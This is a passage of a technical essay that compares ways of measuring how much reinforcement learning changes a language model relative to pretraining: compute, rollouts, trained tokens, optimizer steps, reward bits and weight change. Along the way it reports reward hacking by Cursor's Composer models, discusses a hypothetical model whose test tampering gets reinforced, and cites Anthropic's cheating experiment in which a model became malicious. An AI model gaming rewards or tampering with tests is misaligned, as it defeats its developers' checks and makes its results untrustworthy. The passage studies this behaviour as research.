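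Reversing the sign of every reward would also leave the compute per token unchanged, but it would train the model to fail. Less extreme changes to the reward are routine. While training Composer 2, Cursor saw the model start to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or stop using any tool except the terminal, and occasionally added rewards to correct such habits. Calculating an added reward takes little compute compared with generating the rollouts, so runs with and without it would have nearly the same FLOP count but produce models that behave visibly differently.

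Small numerical details can determine whether RL training works. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how Cursor used a 4-bit number format for the forward pass in RL. When Cursor converted numbers to that format with a fast approximation of division, training broke down after roughly a hundred steps. With exact division, it remained stable. Although the two setups used almost the same compute per step, only one produced a working model.

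These cases show that compute fails the requirement that a measure change only when behaviour does. Compute also predicts dispositions poorly, since the two runs in Anthropic's cheating experiment differed only by a few words in the prompts.

### Compute within a fixed recipe

A defender of compute can accept these points and reply that nobody compares runs with learning rates of zero or reversed rewards. If runs share the same base model, tasks, reward, algorithm and settings and differ only in length, compute rises together with rollouts, tokens and optimizer steps. A model with twice the RL compute has then had about twice as much of the same training.

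Good evidence supports this reply where skill is concerned. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which supplied one of the ratios for R1-Zero above, found that under a stable recipe the pass rate follows an S-shaped curve as compute increases, and that the later part of a run can be predicted from the early part. The curve levelled off at different heights for different recipes, so the same compute produced different results when the recipe changed. Composer 2's scores also rose steadily throughout its RL run.

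The reply is weaker for dispositions. Within one run, compute orders the checkpoints correctly but doesn't measure how much their behaviour differs. For example, R1-Zero's habit of writing "wait" developed mostly in the last quarter of training. Recipes also rarely stay fixed for long. Cursor changed the mix of tasks during both of its runs and added rewards during the first, so RL compute late in a run trained the model on something different from RL compute at the start. Comparing two companies' ratios is harder still, since almost nothing about their recipes is the same.

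Composer is still the obvious place to look for the change of character that the pessimistic argument predicts, because its compute ratio may already be well above one. Cursor observed more reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. In some of the synthetic tasks, the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. Once it found a leftover cache file and worked out the file's format to recover part of the deleted code. Another time it decompiled a program to reconstruct a missing interface.

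A resourceful human programmer might have tried either trick. Cursor links the increasingly sophisticated workarounds to the model becoming more adept, which would be a change in capability, but they could also reflect a growing willingness to look for shortcuts. Cursor's additional evaluations of Composer 2 test behaviors such as following instructions, handling ambiguous requests and not editing code when the user only asked a question, and they do not distinguish between these explanations. A better test would give Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2.5 the same loopholes, make sure both models know how to exploit them, and count how often each does.

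## Rollouts, trained tokens and optimizer steps as measures

A FLOP total for RL includes both generating rollouts, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, and training on some of those rollouts, which changes them. To measure how much RL altered the model, it seems natural to count only the training. A popular model uses the same kind of computation to generate huge amounts of text for users after release, and nobody counts that as training.

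The opposing view is that generation should be counted, because RL can only strengthen behaviour that appears in a rollout. Finding behaviour worth strengthening may be most of the work.

### Splitting the compute

Suppose a network has N active weights. As in the calculation for R1-Zero, generating a token costs about 2N FLOP and training on it costs about 6N. If the model generates T tokens and the algorithm trains on a fraction f of them, then:

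- generation takes 2NT FLOP
- training takes 6NfT FLOP
- generation's share of the total is 2 / (2 + 6f)

| Fraction of generated tokens trained on | Generation's share of FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 77% |
| 0.04 | 89% |

Some recipes add a forward pass through a reference model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran pretraining and RL on small models that play chess. They counted 10N per RL token with a reference model and 8N without one.

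The last row of the table is close to a real case. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) trained an 8-billion-weight model as a customer-service agent. The system processed 2.49 billion tokens during generation but trained on only 108 million, so generation took 89% of the FLOP. Filtering explains only part of the gap, since at least 8 of the 20 groups in each batch passed the filter. The generation figure also includes input text, and an agent probably has to process much of the conversation again at every turn.

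If only training passes count, RL and pretraining both use 6N FLOPs per trained token, so the ratio of their FLOPs equals the ratio of their trained tokens. For R1-Zero, counting only these passes lowers RL's share from about 0.4% to about 0.18%.

However, if only training passes count, evolution strategies involve no training, even though they change the weights. This alternative to policy gradients makes random changes to the weights, scores the answers that each altered copy generates, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well, without a backward pass. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares evolution strategies with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method described at the start. The evolution runs used 90,000 rollouts each and the GRPO runs 19,200, yet GRPO used 1.2 to 1.3 times as many FLOP, because it used five times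 as many per token and its rollouts were longer.

### Why generation takes most of the GPU time

Generation usually takes a larger share of GPU time than of FLOP. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model must generate them one at a time, and the chip must fetch the weights from memory for every token.

A model with 8 billion weights, stored in 16 bits each, fills 16 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 reads memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, so fetching the weights takes about 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token would take about 0.016 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. A chip generating a single answer would therefore spend more than 99% of its time waiting for memory.

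Writing many answers in parallel speeds up rollouts, because the chip can use each load of the weights for all of them. But each answer also needs its own cache of intermediate results from the earlier text, and this cache grows with the answer. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies the repeated loading of weights and caches as the main limit on rollout speed. In training, by contrast, the whole answer already exists, so the chip can process all its tokens at once.

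Uneven answer lengths waste more time. *EfficientRollout* (2026) describes one step of a run with Llama 3.1 8B in which 99% of the answers finished within 30 seconds but the last took about 123 seconds. Most of the chips sit idle until the longest answer is done, unless the system has other work for them.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports how the Allen Institute for AI divided GPUs between generation and training for its open reasoning models. For the 32-billion-weight model, it used 20 nodes of eight H100s for generation and 8 nodes for training, and the training nodes spent 75% of their time waiting for rollouts. The institute estimates that generation used about 5 times as much GPU capacity as training. Its figures seem to imply 10 times, since 8 nodes that are busy a quarter of the time do as much work as 2 that are always busy. The same calculation does give the institute's estimate of 14 times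 for the 7-billion-weight model, which used 7 nodes for generation and 2 for training. In one run that the institute calls broadly representative, a step took 1,000 seconds, of which training took 125.

A ratio of 5 means generation took 83% of the GPU time in use, and a ratio of 14 means 93%. In other papers, the share varies with answer length. *EfficientRollout* reports an average of 64% of step time for a 7-billion-parameter model. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more.

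GPU time also depends on software unrelated to what the model learns. The Allen Institute's first RL run for the 7-billion-weight model took about 15 days. It later repeated the run on improved infrastructure and got similar performance in 6 days. If both runs used the same number of chips, the ratio of RL to pretraining in GPU-hours fell by 60% with little apparent effect on the model.

### Rollouts that leave no direct trace

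A group whose rollouts all pass or all fail has advantages of zero, so the model learns nothing from it. For a group of G rollouts with pass rate p, the probability of this is:

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

| Pass rate | 8 rollouts per group | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | practically zero |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Groups in which every rollout gets the same reward are common in practice. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) counted them over the first 200 steps of training for three sizes of Qwen3 base model, with 2,048 rollouts per step in groups of eight. For the smallest model, 692 rollouts per step, or 34%, came from groups with mixed results. About 61% of the groups failed completely and 5% passed completely. For the larger models, 44% to 49% of the groups were mixed, and a larger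 share of the rest passed completely. DeepSeek did not publish this figure for R1-Zero. If half of its groups had equal rewards, the number of trained tokens that carried any reward signal would fall from 0.18% of the pretraining token count to 0.09%.

These groups can still change the model, because a KL penalty can pull it towards its reference copy while the algorithm processes them. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) describes them as producing no reward-driven signal, which is more precise than "no trace".

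The numbers of rollouts and trained tokens depend on how the system handles equal-reward groups. If it leaves them in the batch, *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that it computes a full backward pass and then multiplies the result by zero. A naive count of trained tokens would include those tokens. If the system filters the groups out, the number of trained tokens falls, but the number of rollouts may rise because it has to generate replacements. The Allen Institute keeps generating until it has a full batch of rollouts from mixed groups. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) objects that such filtering finds the useless groups only after generating them, and instead predicts each problem's difficulty beforehand. Two developers could therefore give their models nearly the same updates and report very different numbers of rollouts.

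Rollouts may also contribute less to training if they are stale, meaning that older weights produced them. The basic policy-gradient calculation assumes that the current weights produced the rollouts, but SemiAnalysis explains that waiting for every rollout to finish before each update leaves much of the system idle. Many systems therefore keep generating while training continues. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a system in which new weights can arrive in the middle of an answer, so several versions of the model may write parts of the same rollout. An algorithm can reduce such a rollout's influence on the update, or discard the rollout if it is too old. Many algorithms also stop pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set amount, often 20%, since the model wrote the token. So even a rollout with a large advantage can contain tokens that have no effect on the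 weights.

A rollout can still influence the model without being used in an update. Before RL, the Allen Institute had the 7-billion-weight model write eight answers to each candidate problem, then removed the problems the model solved more than 62.5% of the time. The model never trained on those answers, but they determined which problems were used in RL.

### The case for counting generation

If a model passes a task at rate p, it needs about 1/p rollouts on average to produce one success. At a pass rate of 1%, that means 100 rollouts, and generation would take 97% of the FLOP if the algorithm trained only on the successes. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) therefore includes failed attempts in the compute needed to find a correct answer. Counting only the training pass would treat a success like any other text of the same length, even though it was selected from about 100 attempts.

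How much a model generates also limits which behaviours RL can reinforce. If a model tampers with its tests in one rollout out of 1,000, and tampering earns full reward, the chance of seeing it in eight rollouts is 0.8%. With 10,000 rollouts, it is practically certain to appear, and the algorithm can then make it more common. Something similar happened with skill in the chess experiments. RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred on easy puzzles, but on hard ones it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent. It also reinforced incorrect moves on the hard puzzles.

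More rollouts also make each update more accurate. The algorithm estimates the best direction in which to change the weights from a random sample of rollouts. If the rollouts are independent, the noise in this estimate falls with the square root of their number, so four times as many halve it. In commercial RL, a typical batch for a 32-billion-weight model holds about 8,000 rollouts, according to *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025), partly so that it contains enough successes.

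Despite these good reasons to care about generation, it doesn't measure how much a model has changed. Suppose a developer saves every batch from an RL run, including the advantages, and applies the same updates to a fresh copy of the base model. The second model would be identical to the first, apart from numerical error, even though the developer generated no new rollouts to train it. Generation affects the weights only by determining the updates. The amount of generation is evidence of how extensive the search was, which helps explain where a behaviour came from, but two searches of the same size can produce very different results.

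The number of rollouts does badly on the three tests introduced at the start. First, a rollout has no clear counterpart in pretraining. If it corresponds to one 4,096-token sequence of pretraining text, R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts equal 0.15% of pretraining. If it corresponds to one token, which is one scored prediction, they equal 0.000036%. The count fails the second test because groups of rollouts with equal rewards raise it without changing the model. On the third test, the tampering example suggests that the count may help predict dispositions, but only for someone who already knows how often the model tampers and whether the scorer rewards it.

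Generated tokens provide a common unit but are otherwise little better than rollouts as a measure. Gill and colleagues tested a controller that predicted whether a rollout would succeed and, when confidence was high, stopped it early and used the prediction as the reward. In one setting, this cut the tokens processed in generation from 2.49 billion to 1.25 billion and total FLOP by 47%. The agent's pass rate stayed within one standard deviation of the original, so half of the generation had apparently contributed little to its skill.

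### Tokens trained on

Trained tokens are a better candidate because both stages have them. Each token enters the loss in the same way, except that reinforcement learning weights it by the advantage, so as a first approximation one might count trained tokens equally in both stages.

The approximation fails because a model's own text is already likely under the model. Suppose the next word can only be "cat" or "dog", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Training on "cat" pushes up the model's score for "cat" by an amount proportional to 0.3, the probability it was missing. Training on "dog" pushes the same score down in proportion to 0.7. If the model trains on its own samples with every advantage equal to 1, the average push is:

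0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

This holds for any number of possible words. On average, a model learns nothing from its own samples unless the advantages differ. Now suppose that people write "cat" only half the time. Training on human text gives an average push of:

0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.7 = −0.2

Human text moves the model towards human usage without any reward. The pushes also differ in size. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.99 produces a push of only 0.01, while one at 0.1 produces a push of 0.9. A model writing its own answer rarely picks a token to which it gives a very low probability, but people often write one. A model may learn a useful trick more easily when it comes in the model's own words, which would favour RL. A token count measures neither this effect nor the size of the pushes.

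Long answers can also give noisier gradients, as Jang (2026) shows in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, a correction to an earlier tutorial. The gradient for a whole answer is a sum over its tokens, and the variance of a sum includes a covariance for every pair of terms, so in the worst case it grows with the square of the answer's length. The gradient from a 10,000-token answer could have up to 100 times the variance of the gradient from a 1,000-token answer. Each answer receives a single score, but the longer one would count as ten times as much training when measured in trained tokens.

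Trained tokens pass the first test. They can come close to passing the second if the count leaves out tokens with zero advantage, but updates can still cancel one another, so a model could train on many tokens and end up where it began. They do poorly on the third. In Anthropic's cheating experiment, a difference in the prompts made one model malicious and not the other, but the count would leave out the prompts because RL normally trains only on the answers.

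### Optimizer steps

The case for counting optimizer steps is that the weights change only when the optimizer applies an update, not during generation, scoring or backward passes. Every stage of training also has these steps, and even evolution strategies take them.

Optimizer steps vary in size. The learning rate scales each update, the batch size determines how much data goes into it, and clipping limits it. Typical settings differ greatly between pretraining and reinforcement learning, for example in DeepSeek's models and the chess models.

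| | Learning rate | Batch |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 pretraining | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ for most of the run | 63 million tokens |
| R1-Zero RL | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 million tokens |
| Chess pretraining | 10⁻³, falling to 10⁻⁴ | 0.52 million tokens |
| Chess RL | 10⁻⁵ | 2,048 rollouts |

The main or peak learning rate in pretraining was about 73 times the RL rate for DeepSeek and 100 times the RL rate for the chess models. DeepSeek's RL batch was much smaller than its pretraining batch, but the chess models' RL batch was larger than their pretraining batch if the average rollout had more than 256 tokens. Therefore, no single conversion factor would make an RL step comparable to a pretraining step in both projects.

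"Clipping" refers to different operations in pretraining and RL. When Shen and colleagues pretrained the chess models, they capped the overall size of the gradient at 1.0, which shrinks unusually large updates. In RL, they used a rule that stops a token from contributing to the update once its probability has moved by 20%.

Many developers use an optimizer from the Adam family, which further complicates the count. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a weak gradient can move a weight about as far as a strong one if it points the same way each time. The learning rate then matters more than the strength of the reward signal. Multiplying steps by learning rate, as in the earlier calculation for R1-Zero, partly corrects for this and lowers the ratio from 4.3% to 0.07%.

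Olmo 3 shows that raw step counts are unreliable for comparing projects. Pretraining the 32-billion-weight model on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 656,000 steps, at about 8.4 million tokens per batch. The institute released the first reasoning version after 750 steps of RL, or 0.11% of the pretraining count, and continued to 2,300 steps, or 0.35%, for Olmo 3.1. By step count, R1-Zero had about twelve times as much RL relative to pretraining as Olmo 3.1. Batch size choices could account for much of that gap, but step counts alone aren't enough to determine how much.

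*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) finds that early training contributes a disproportionate share of the gain in skill, so steps are unequal even within one run. Steps therefore pass the first test only in that they can be counted in both stages. They fail the second because a step with a learning rate of zero still counts. A step count also doesn't show how dispositions change, since it treats a step that makes a model more honest the same as one that makes it readier to cheat.

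## Bits of reward as the measure

Counting bits of information measures how much a model could learn from its training, whereas rollouts, tokens and optimizer steps measure how much training took place. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. By this count, R1-Zero's RL supplied at most one bit for every six million bits in its pretraining text. Of the measures compared, this one gives the figures most favourable to the view that RL is too small to change a model's character.

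One reason to measure training in bits of reward is that a model can't learn more about what earns reward than its rewards convey, however many chips the developer uses. The count also doesn't depend on hardware or the number of weights, and it excludes rollouts whose result was certain in advance, which inflate counts of compute and tokens.

### How many bits each stage supplies

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, compares how much information a model receives in pretraining and in RL. In pretraining, the model gets a token's worth of information for every token it processes. In RL on tasks that a program can check, it may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives one bit indicating success or failure. Ord concludes that moving from pretraining to RL cuts the information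 available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Thinking Machines estimates that RL provides about 1,000 times less information per token than pretraining when rollouts are thousands of tokens long.

Such figures come from the probability a model gives to each next token. If that probability is q, seeing the token conveys log₂(1/q) bits. This is the pretraining loss in base 2, so the average number of bits per token can be read off the loss. Ord describes how this number changes during training. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gets about 16 bits from each token. Once it has learned how common each token is, it gets about 11, and for most of pretraining, when it can also use the context, it gets about 3. Thinking Machines uses about 1 bit per token, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V3-Base is 2.2 bits.

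Now take a pass-or-fail reward on a task with pass rate p. A pass conveys log₂(1/p) bits and a failure log₂(1/(1 − p)). The average, weighted by how often each occurs, is the entropy of the reward:

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

At a pass rate of 50%, a pass and a failure each convey one bit. At 1%, a pass conveys 6.6 bits, but 99 rollouts out of 100 fail, and each failure conveys only 0.014 bits because the model was almost certain to fail. The average is 0.081 bits per rollout. The table spreads these amounts over a rollout of 100,000 tokens and compares them with 2.2 bits per token of pretraining.

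| Pass rate | Bits per rollout | Bits per token | Pretraining bits per token ÷ RL bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.00001 | 220,000 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 0.0000047 | 470,000 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.081 | 0.00000081 | 2.7 million |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.011 | 0.00000011 | 19 million |

Ord assumes more than 10,000 tokens per rollout for reasoning models of o1's generation, and guesses a million for tasks that take a person an hour or more. With 3 bits per pretraining token, those lengths give gaps of at least a factor of 30,000 and 3 million. A gap of only 1,000 would require rollouts of about 300 tokens. R1-Zero's rollouts are roughly 5,000 tokens long, which gives a gap of at least 11,000.

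The gap widens as tasks get longer. If a developer uses ten times as much compute on RL because each task takes ten times as many tokens, the number of rewards stays the same. This matters for the pessimistic argument that RL is catching up with pretraining, because a steep rise in RL compute, like the one Cursor reported for its Composer models, could come with a much smaller rise in reward bits.

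Ord checks the pretraining figure against the size of GPT-4, using estimates of 10¹² weights and 10¹³ training tokens. At about 30 bits of storage per weight, the model has room for 3 bits per token, which matches the estimate of what each token supplies, though probably by coincidence. Thinking Machines cites experiments in which networks could store only about 2 bits per weight, which would give GPT-4 room for only 0.2 bits per token. That is still 2,000 times the information per token from a coin-flip reward given once every 10,000 tokens.

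### Why a large gradient does not carry more bits

Thinking Machines gives a short proof that the gradient from a single rollout can convey no more information than the reward does. A one-bit reward therefore limits the gradient to one bit, even though the gradient contains a number for every weight in the model, often billions of them.

Let R be the reward function, the rule that determines which answers score well. Information about R reaches the model only through training. The update from one rollout is G = S × A, where S is the direction of weight change that makes the rollout more likely and A is the advantage.

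1. S depends on the rollout and the current weights, both of which exist before the scorer does anything. Given the training history, S therefore carries no information about R.
2. A is the only part of the update that depends on R.
3. Multiplying two quantities cannot create information about R that they did not already contain. This is a case of the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory.

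If I(X; R) is the information that X carries about R, and everything is conditional on the training history, then:

I(G; R) ≤ I(S, A; R) = I(A; R ∣ S) ≤ H(A)

If the advantage can take B different values, its entropy H(A) is at most log₂ B bits, however many weights the model has. The rollout determines which weights change and in what proportions, but the model itself generated the rollout.

The limit for a group of rollouts on the same problem depends on the task. The number of successes among K rollouts can be anything from 0 to K, so it conveys at most log₂(K + 1) bits. That is 3.2 bits for a group of 8, 4.1 for 16 and 6.0 for 64. The rewards also show which rollouts succeeded, which can raise the total to K bits. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, use this higher limit and count K × H(p) bits per prompt.

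On a problem with one correct answer, however, rollouts that give the same answer must get the same reward. A group of K rollouts contains at most K different answers, and either one of them is right or none is. That again leaves at most K + 1 possibilities, so the group's rewards can supply at most log₂(K + 1) bits about the problem. R1-Zero's run had 332,800 groups of 16 rollouts. If all its problems had been of this kind, the rewards would have supplied at most 1.4 million bits instead of 5.3 million.

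### Experiments on the bit count

If RL supplies so little information, a very small change to the model should be able to store it all. Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to each weight matrix. The rank is the width of the thin matrices, and its minimum is 1.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B because the obvious alternatives, the Qwen models, had seen pretraining data that improved their mathematics. After RL on two sets of mathematics problems, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as training every weight, even at rank 1. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so its rewards conveyed at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter had 3 million trainable weights, enough to store about 6 million bits at 2 bits per weight. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, low-rank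 adapters kept up with full training at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks, as if they had run out of capacity.

The contrast with fine-tuning supports the bit count, but the RL result alone is weak evidence for it. The adapter had about 19 times the capacity it needed, so it would probably have performed just as well if each rollout had conveyed ten bits.

In a Stanford course project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (2026), Gernitis tried to make the test stricter by varying the number of rewards. All 54 runs trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with the same algorithm, but they gave one reward for the final answer, for each reasoning step, or for each token. The token rewards were based on comparing each token's probability under a larger model, Qwen3-8B, with its probability under the smaller one. If capacity had to grow with information, the denser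 rewards should have needed higher ranks, but rank-1 LoRA matched full training with all three kinds of reward.

Gernitis concludes that the information in the reward does not determine how large an adapter has to be, but the runs may have been too short to support this. Each run had 1,600 rollouts of at most 1,536 tokens, or at most about 2.5 million tokens. Based on Gernitis's estimate of its relative size, a rank-1 adapter for this model has between 170,000 and 1.7 million weights and could store 0.3 to 3.4 million bits. Even the token rewards might not have carried enough information to fill that capacity. The accuracy scores also came from only 100 test problems, too few to detect small differences between ranks.

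In the same runs, rewards for the final answer conveyed at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, and raised average accuracy from 37.5% to 52%. Token rewards were up to 1,536 times as numerous but raised accuracy only to 43%. The extra information per rollout did not produce more skill, because much of it concerned resemblance to the larger model rather than correctness, and the larger model's answers were usually too long for the 1,536-token limit.

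In *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab tested token rewards from a better-matched teacher. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base by RL on mathematics, then used the trained model to score every token written by a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps, whereas RL had taken 70. Going by the ratio of bits, the speed-up should have been in the thousands, since the copy received one score per token instead of one per rollout. The actual speed-up was 7 to 10 times in steps and 50 to 100 times in compute, and part of the compute saving came from shorter rollouts and smaller batches.

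One likely reason is that the copy had only a limited amount to learn, since the teacher differed from the base model only in what RL had changed. A richer signal could not teach the copy more than that change. *On-Policy Distillation* adds that RL spends most of its compute searching for a good strategy, which another model can then learn quickly.

A much simpler experiment isolates the effect of the pass rate. In 60 runs, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* had a small network memorize a random number between 1 and N. The network needed two attempts regardless of N when it trained directly on the right answer, but 19 attempts for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500 when it received only a reward for being right. Random guessing would take N attempts on average, somewhat fewer than the network needed with only a reward.

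The low pass rate explains this slowness better than the one-bit limit does. Seven yes-or-no questions are enough to find a number between 1 and 100 if each one halves the remaining possibilities, but a guess with a 1% chance of being right conveys only 0.081 bits. Another version of the experiment rewarded guesses for being close, which should have supplied more information. The network then took about 7,000 attempts for N = 10 and failed to finish within 10,000 for the larger values, apparently because it settled on guesses that earned partial credit. In a version with language models, only 3 of 120 runs succeeded, so the study illustrates the theory but is not evidence about language models.

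### Rare successes

The bit count gives more weight to rarer successes, which should change the model more. Finding a solution that the model had one chance in a million of writing conveys 20 bits, while finding one it writes a tenth of the time conveys 3.3. The objection that the bit count treats all successes alike is therefore wrong. Group-relative methods also give a rare success a larger advantage, as the example of one success in eight showed.

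A defender of the bit count can reply that the average already includes this. When success is rarer, each success gives more bits, but the average per rollout is lower. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of success gets 20 bits from each success but needs a million rollouts on average to find one, so it averages about 0.00002 bits per rollout.

That reply works for skill, where developers care about the efficiency of the whole run, but it is less convincing for dispositions. In the earlier example of a model that tampers with its tests in one rollout out of 1,000, the first rewarded case conveys about 10 bits. That is negligible next to the run's total, so an average over the run would hide it, even though it may start a habit.

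### Denser rewards

Thinking Machines acknowledges that the limit of about one bit per rollout may apply only to policy-gradient methods with a single reward at the end. Model-based RL, for instance, also trains the model to predict what it will observe, and an agent can observe a great deal in one rollout. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) similarly attributes the bottleneck to the use of one number to reward each outcome, not to RL itself.

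If a scorer marks each of T tokens as good or bad, the limit rises to T bits. Partial credit also raises the limit. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory convey 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

The value of the extra bits depends on the quality of the scorer. Gernitis's step rewards came from a model that scored each step on whether it looked plausible, without access to the correct answer. Accuracy rose to between 46% and 51% within 20 to 40 training steps. The model being trained then learned to write more and more reasoning steps until it had no room left to give an answer, and accuracy fell to zero. Gernitis blames the way the algorithm added up the step rewards, since the even denser token rewards didn't cause a collapse.

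Dense signals make the bit ratio hard to estimate for recent models. Cursor's method of correcting individual mistakes in Composer 2.5 gives the model a target for every token after a hint. Counting one bit per rollout would leave out almost everything the model learned this way. The count of 5.3 million bits is a reasonable upper limit for R1-Zero, which learned from simple rule-based rewards, but outsiders could not calculate a comparable figure for a model whose developer mixes several kinds of feedback.

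### Information about different things

A more basic problem is that the two stages' bits measure different things. The pretraining count measures how surprising the text was, while the RL count measures how much the model could learn about the reward function. This makes the ratio between them hard to interpret.

Much of the surprise in text is useless. Ord gives the example of the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, and warns that the information argument may therefore be much weaker than it first seems. Thinking Machines similarly describes the total loss as an upper limit on what it would take to memorize the text, which is more than a model needs to generalize from it.

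During RL, the model picks each token partly at random, so 27 billion tokens of R1-Zero's rollouts contain a huge number of bits if bits measure how surprising each token is, as they do in pretraining. The bit count for RL excludes them because, as Morris and colleagues explain, the rollouts contain no useful signal for the task without their rewards. Excluding irrelevant bits is sensible, but then the count for pretraining should also exclude bits that are irrelevant to the task.

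Applying this measure can greatly reduce the gap between imitation and RL. Suppose a person gives the model a correct 10,000-token solution to a problem that it solves 1% of the time. By the pretraining count, the solution might supply 10,000 bits or more. If only correctness matters, it supplies about log₂(1/0.01) = 6.6 bits, because it narrows the model's possible answers to the 1% that work. An RL rollout on the same problem supplies 0.081 bits, so imitation supplies about 80 times as much as RL, compared with more than 100,000 times by the pretraining count. At a pass rate of 50%, each supplies one bit and the gap disappears.

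This difference in relevance may also explain why RL works so quickly. A demonstration doesn't indicate which of its parts matter, so a model that learns from it has to copy everything. Morris and colleagues argue that RL separates the parts that matter from those that don't. Suppose half of a model's rollouts include a check of the result and half open with the word "Okay", independently of each other. Checking raises the pass rate from 40% to 60%, and the opening word makes no difference. The average reward is 0.5, so rollouts with a check have an average advantage of +0.1 and those without one have −0.1. Rollouts that open with "Okay" have an average advantage of zero. Over many rollouts, the updates towards checking add up, while the updates on the opening word cancel out.

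On this account, RL supplies few bits but nearly all of them are about the task, while pretraining mixes the relevant bits with far more irrelevant ones. That would explain how 1,600 rewards could raise accuracy by more than 14 points in Gernitis's experiment. It also fits the finding by Morris and colleagues that RL can achieve most of its gain on simple word problems by training only 13 parameters.

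Pretraining is still the larger source of information when only relevant bits are counted. Even on mathematics, R1-Zero's rewards would match pretraining only if fewer than one in six million bits in the pretraining text were relevant, and mathematical writing surely makes up a larger share than that. The relevance argument does explain why a few relevant bits can have a large effect on a model that has already learned most of what it needs from pretraining.

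The argument also changes when the subject is character instead of mathematics. Promises, excuses and accusations in a novel are noise to a model learning algebra, but the optimist expects them to shape the model's character. Discounting them as irrelevant would discard the evidence for the optimistic case. At the same time, RL strengthens whatever goes along with reward, whether or not anyone intended it. If rollouts that tamper with tests pass more often, the pushes towards tampering add up just as those towards checking one's work do.

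### How much behaviour one bit can change

The bit count limits how much a model can learn about the reward function from its rewards. It sets no comparable limit on how much the model's behaviour can change, because the behaviours may already be in the model, and one bit is enough to specify which of two behaviours to use, however complex they are.

If a base model would play a certain character in one out of every 1,000 conversations, making it play that character every time takes log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits of selection, which is also the KL divergence between the new behaviour and the old. Specifying the character from scratch would take far more bits, but pretraining has already done that. The 5.3 million bits in R1-Zero's rewards would be enough for half a million choices of this size. In practice, RL wastes many of its bits, and it can't reward a behaviour that never appears in a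 rollout. Even so, the total doesn't rule out a change of character.

Ord suggests that scarce information might also limit how widely RL improves a model. Pretraining covers every subject people write about, while RL covers only the tasks that developers choose, so RL may produce deep skill in those tasks and little improvement elsewhere. Ord's examples are game-playing systems, such as an agent that was superhuman at Go but could not play noughts and crosses. If dispositions worked the same way, an optimist could hope that habits learned on programming tasks would not spread to other tasks.

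Anthropic's cheating experiment is evidence against that hope, since the effects of learning to cheat on programming tasks spread well beyond programming. A count of reward bits also could not explain why prompts that asked for the cheating made such a difference, because it measures only how uncertain the rewards were. Reversing every reward would also leave the count unchanged, since H(p) equals H(1 − p).

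## Change in the weights as the measure

Reversing every reward leaves the bit count the same but pushes the weights in the opposite direction. To measure what RL did to a model, one could therefore compare the weights before and after RL instead of measuring what went into training.

The argument for measuring training by the change in weights is that training can affect the released model only by changing them. A run with a learning rate of zero therefore scores zero, as do two updates that cancel out. If the developer releases the weights from before and after training, outsiders can also check the result without relying on the developer's account of the run.

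### Ways to measure an update

Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the update, a list of changes Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on, with one entry per weight. Researchers reduce this list to a single number in several ways:

- The share of weights changed counts the entries that are not zero and ignores their size.
- The L1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes: Σ|Δᵢ|.
- The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: √(ΣΔᵢ²). It gives large individual changes more weight.
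- The spectral norm applies to one weight matrix at a time. It is the largest factor by which the update, acting on an input vector, can multiply that vector's length.
- The rank, also for one matrix, is the number of independent directions in which the update can push the output.
- The Fisher-weighted distance, in its simplest form, is √(ΣFᵢΔᵢ²). Fᵢ measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to weight i: it is the average squared derivative of the log-probability of the model's own answers with respect to that weight.

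These measures can disagree about the same update. The table compares three updates to a matrix of 1,000 × 1,000 weights.

| Update | Share changed | L1 | L2 | Spectral norm | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
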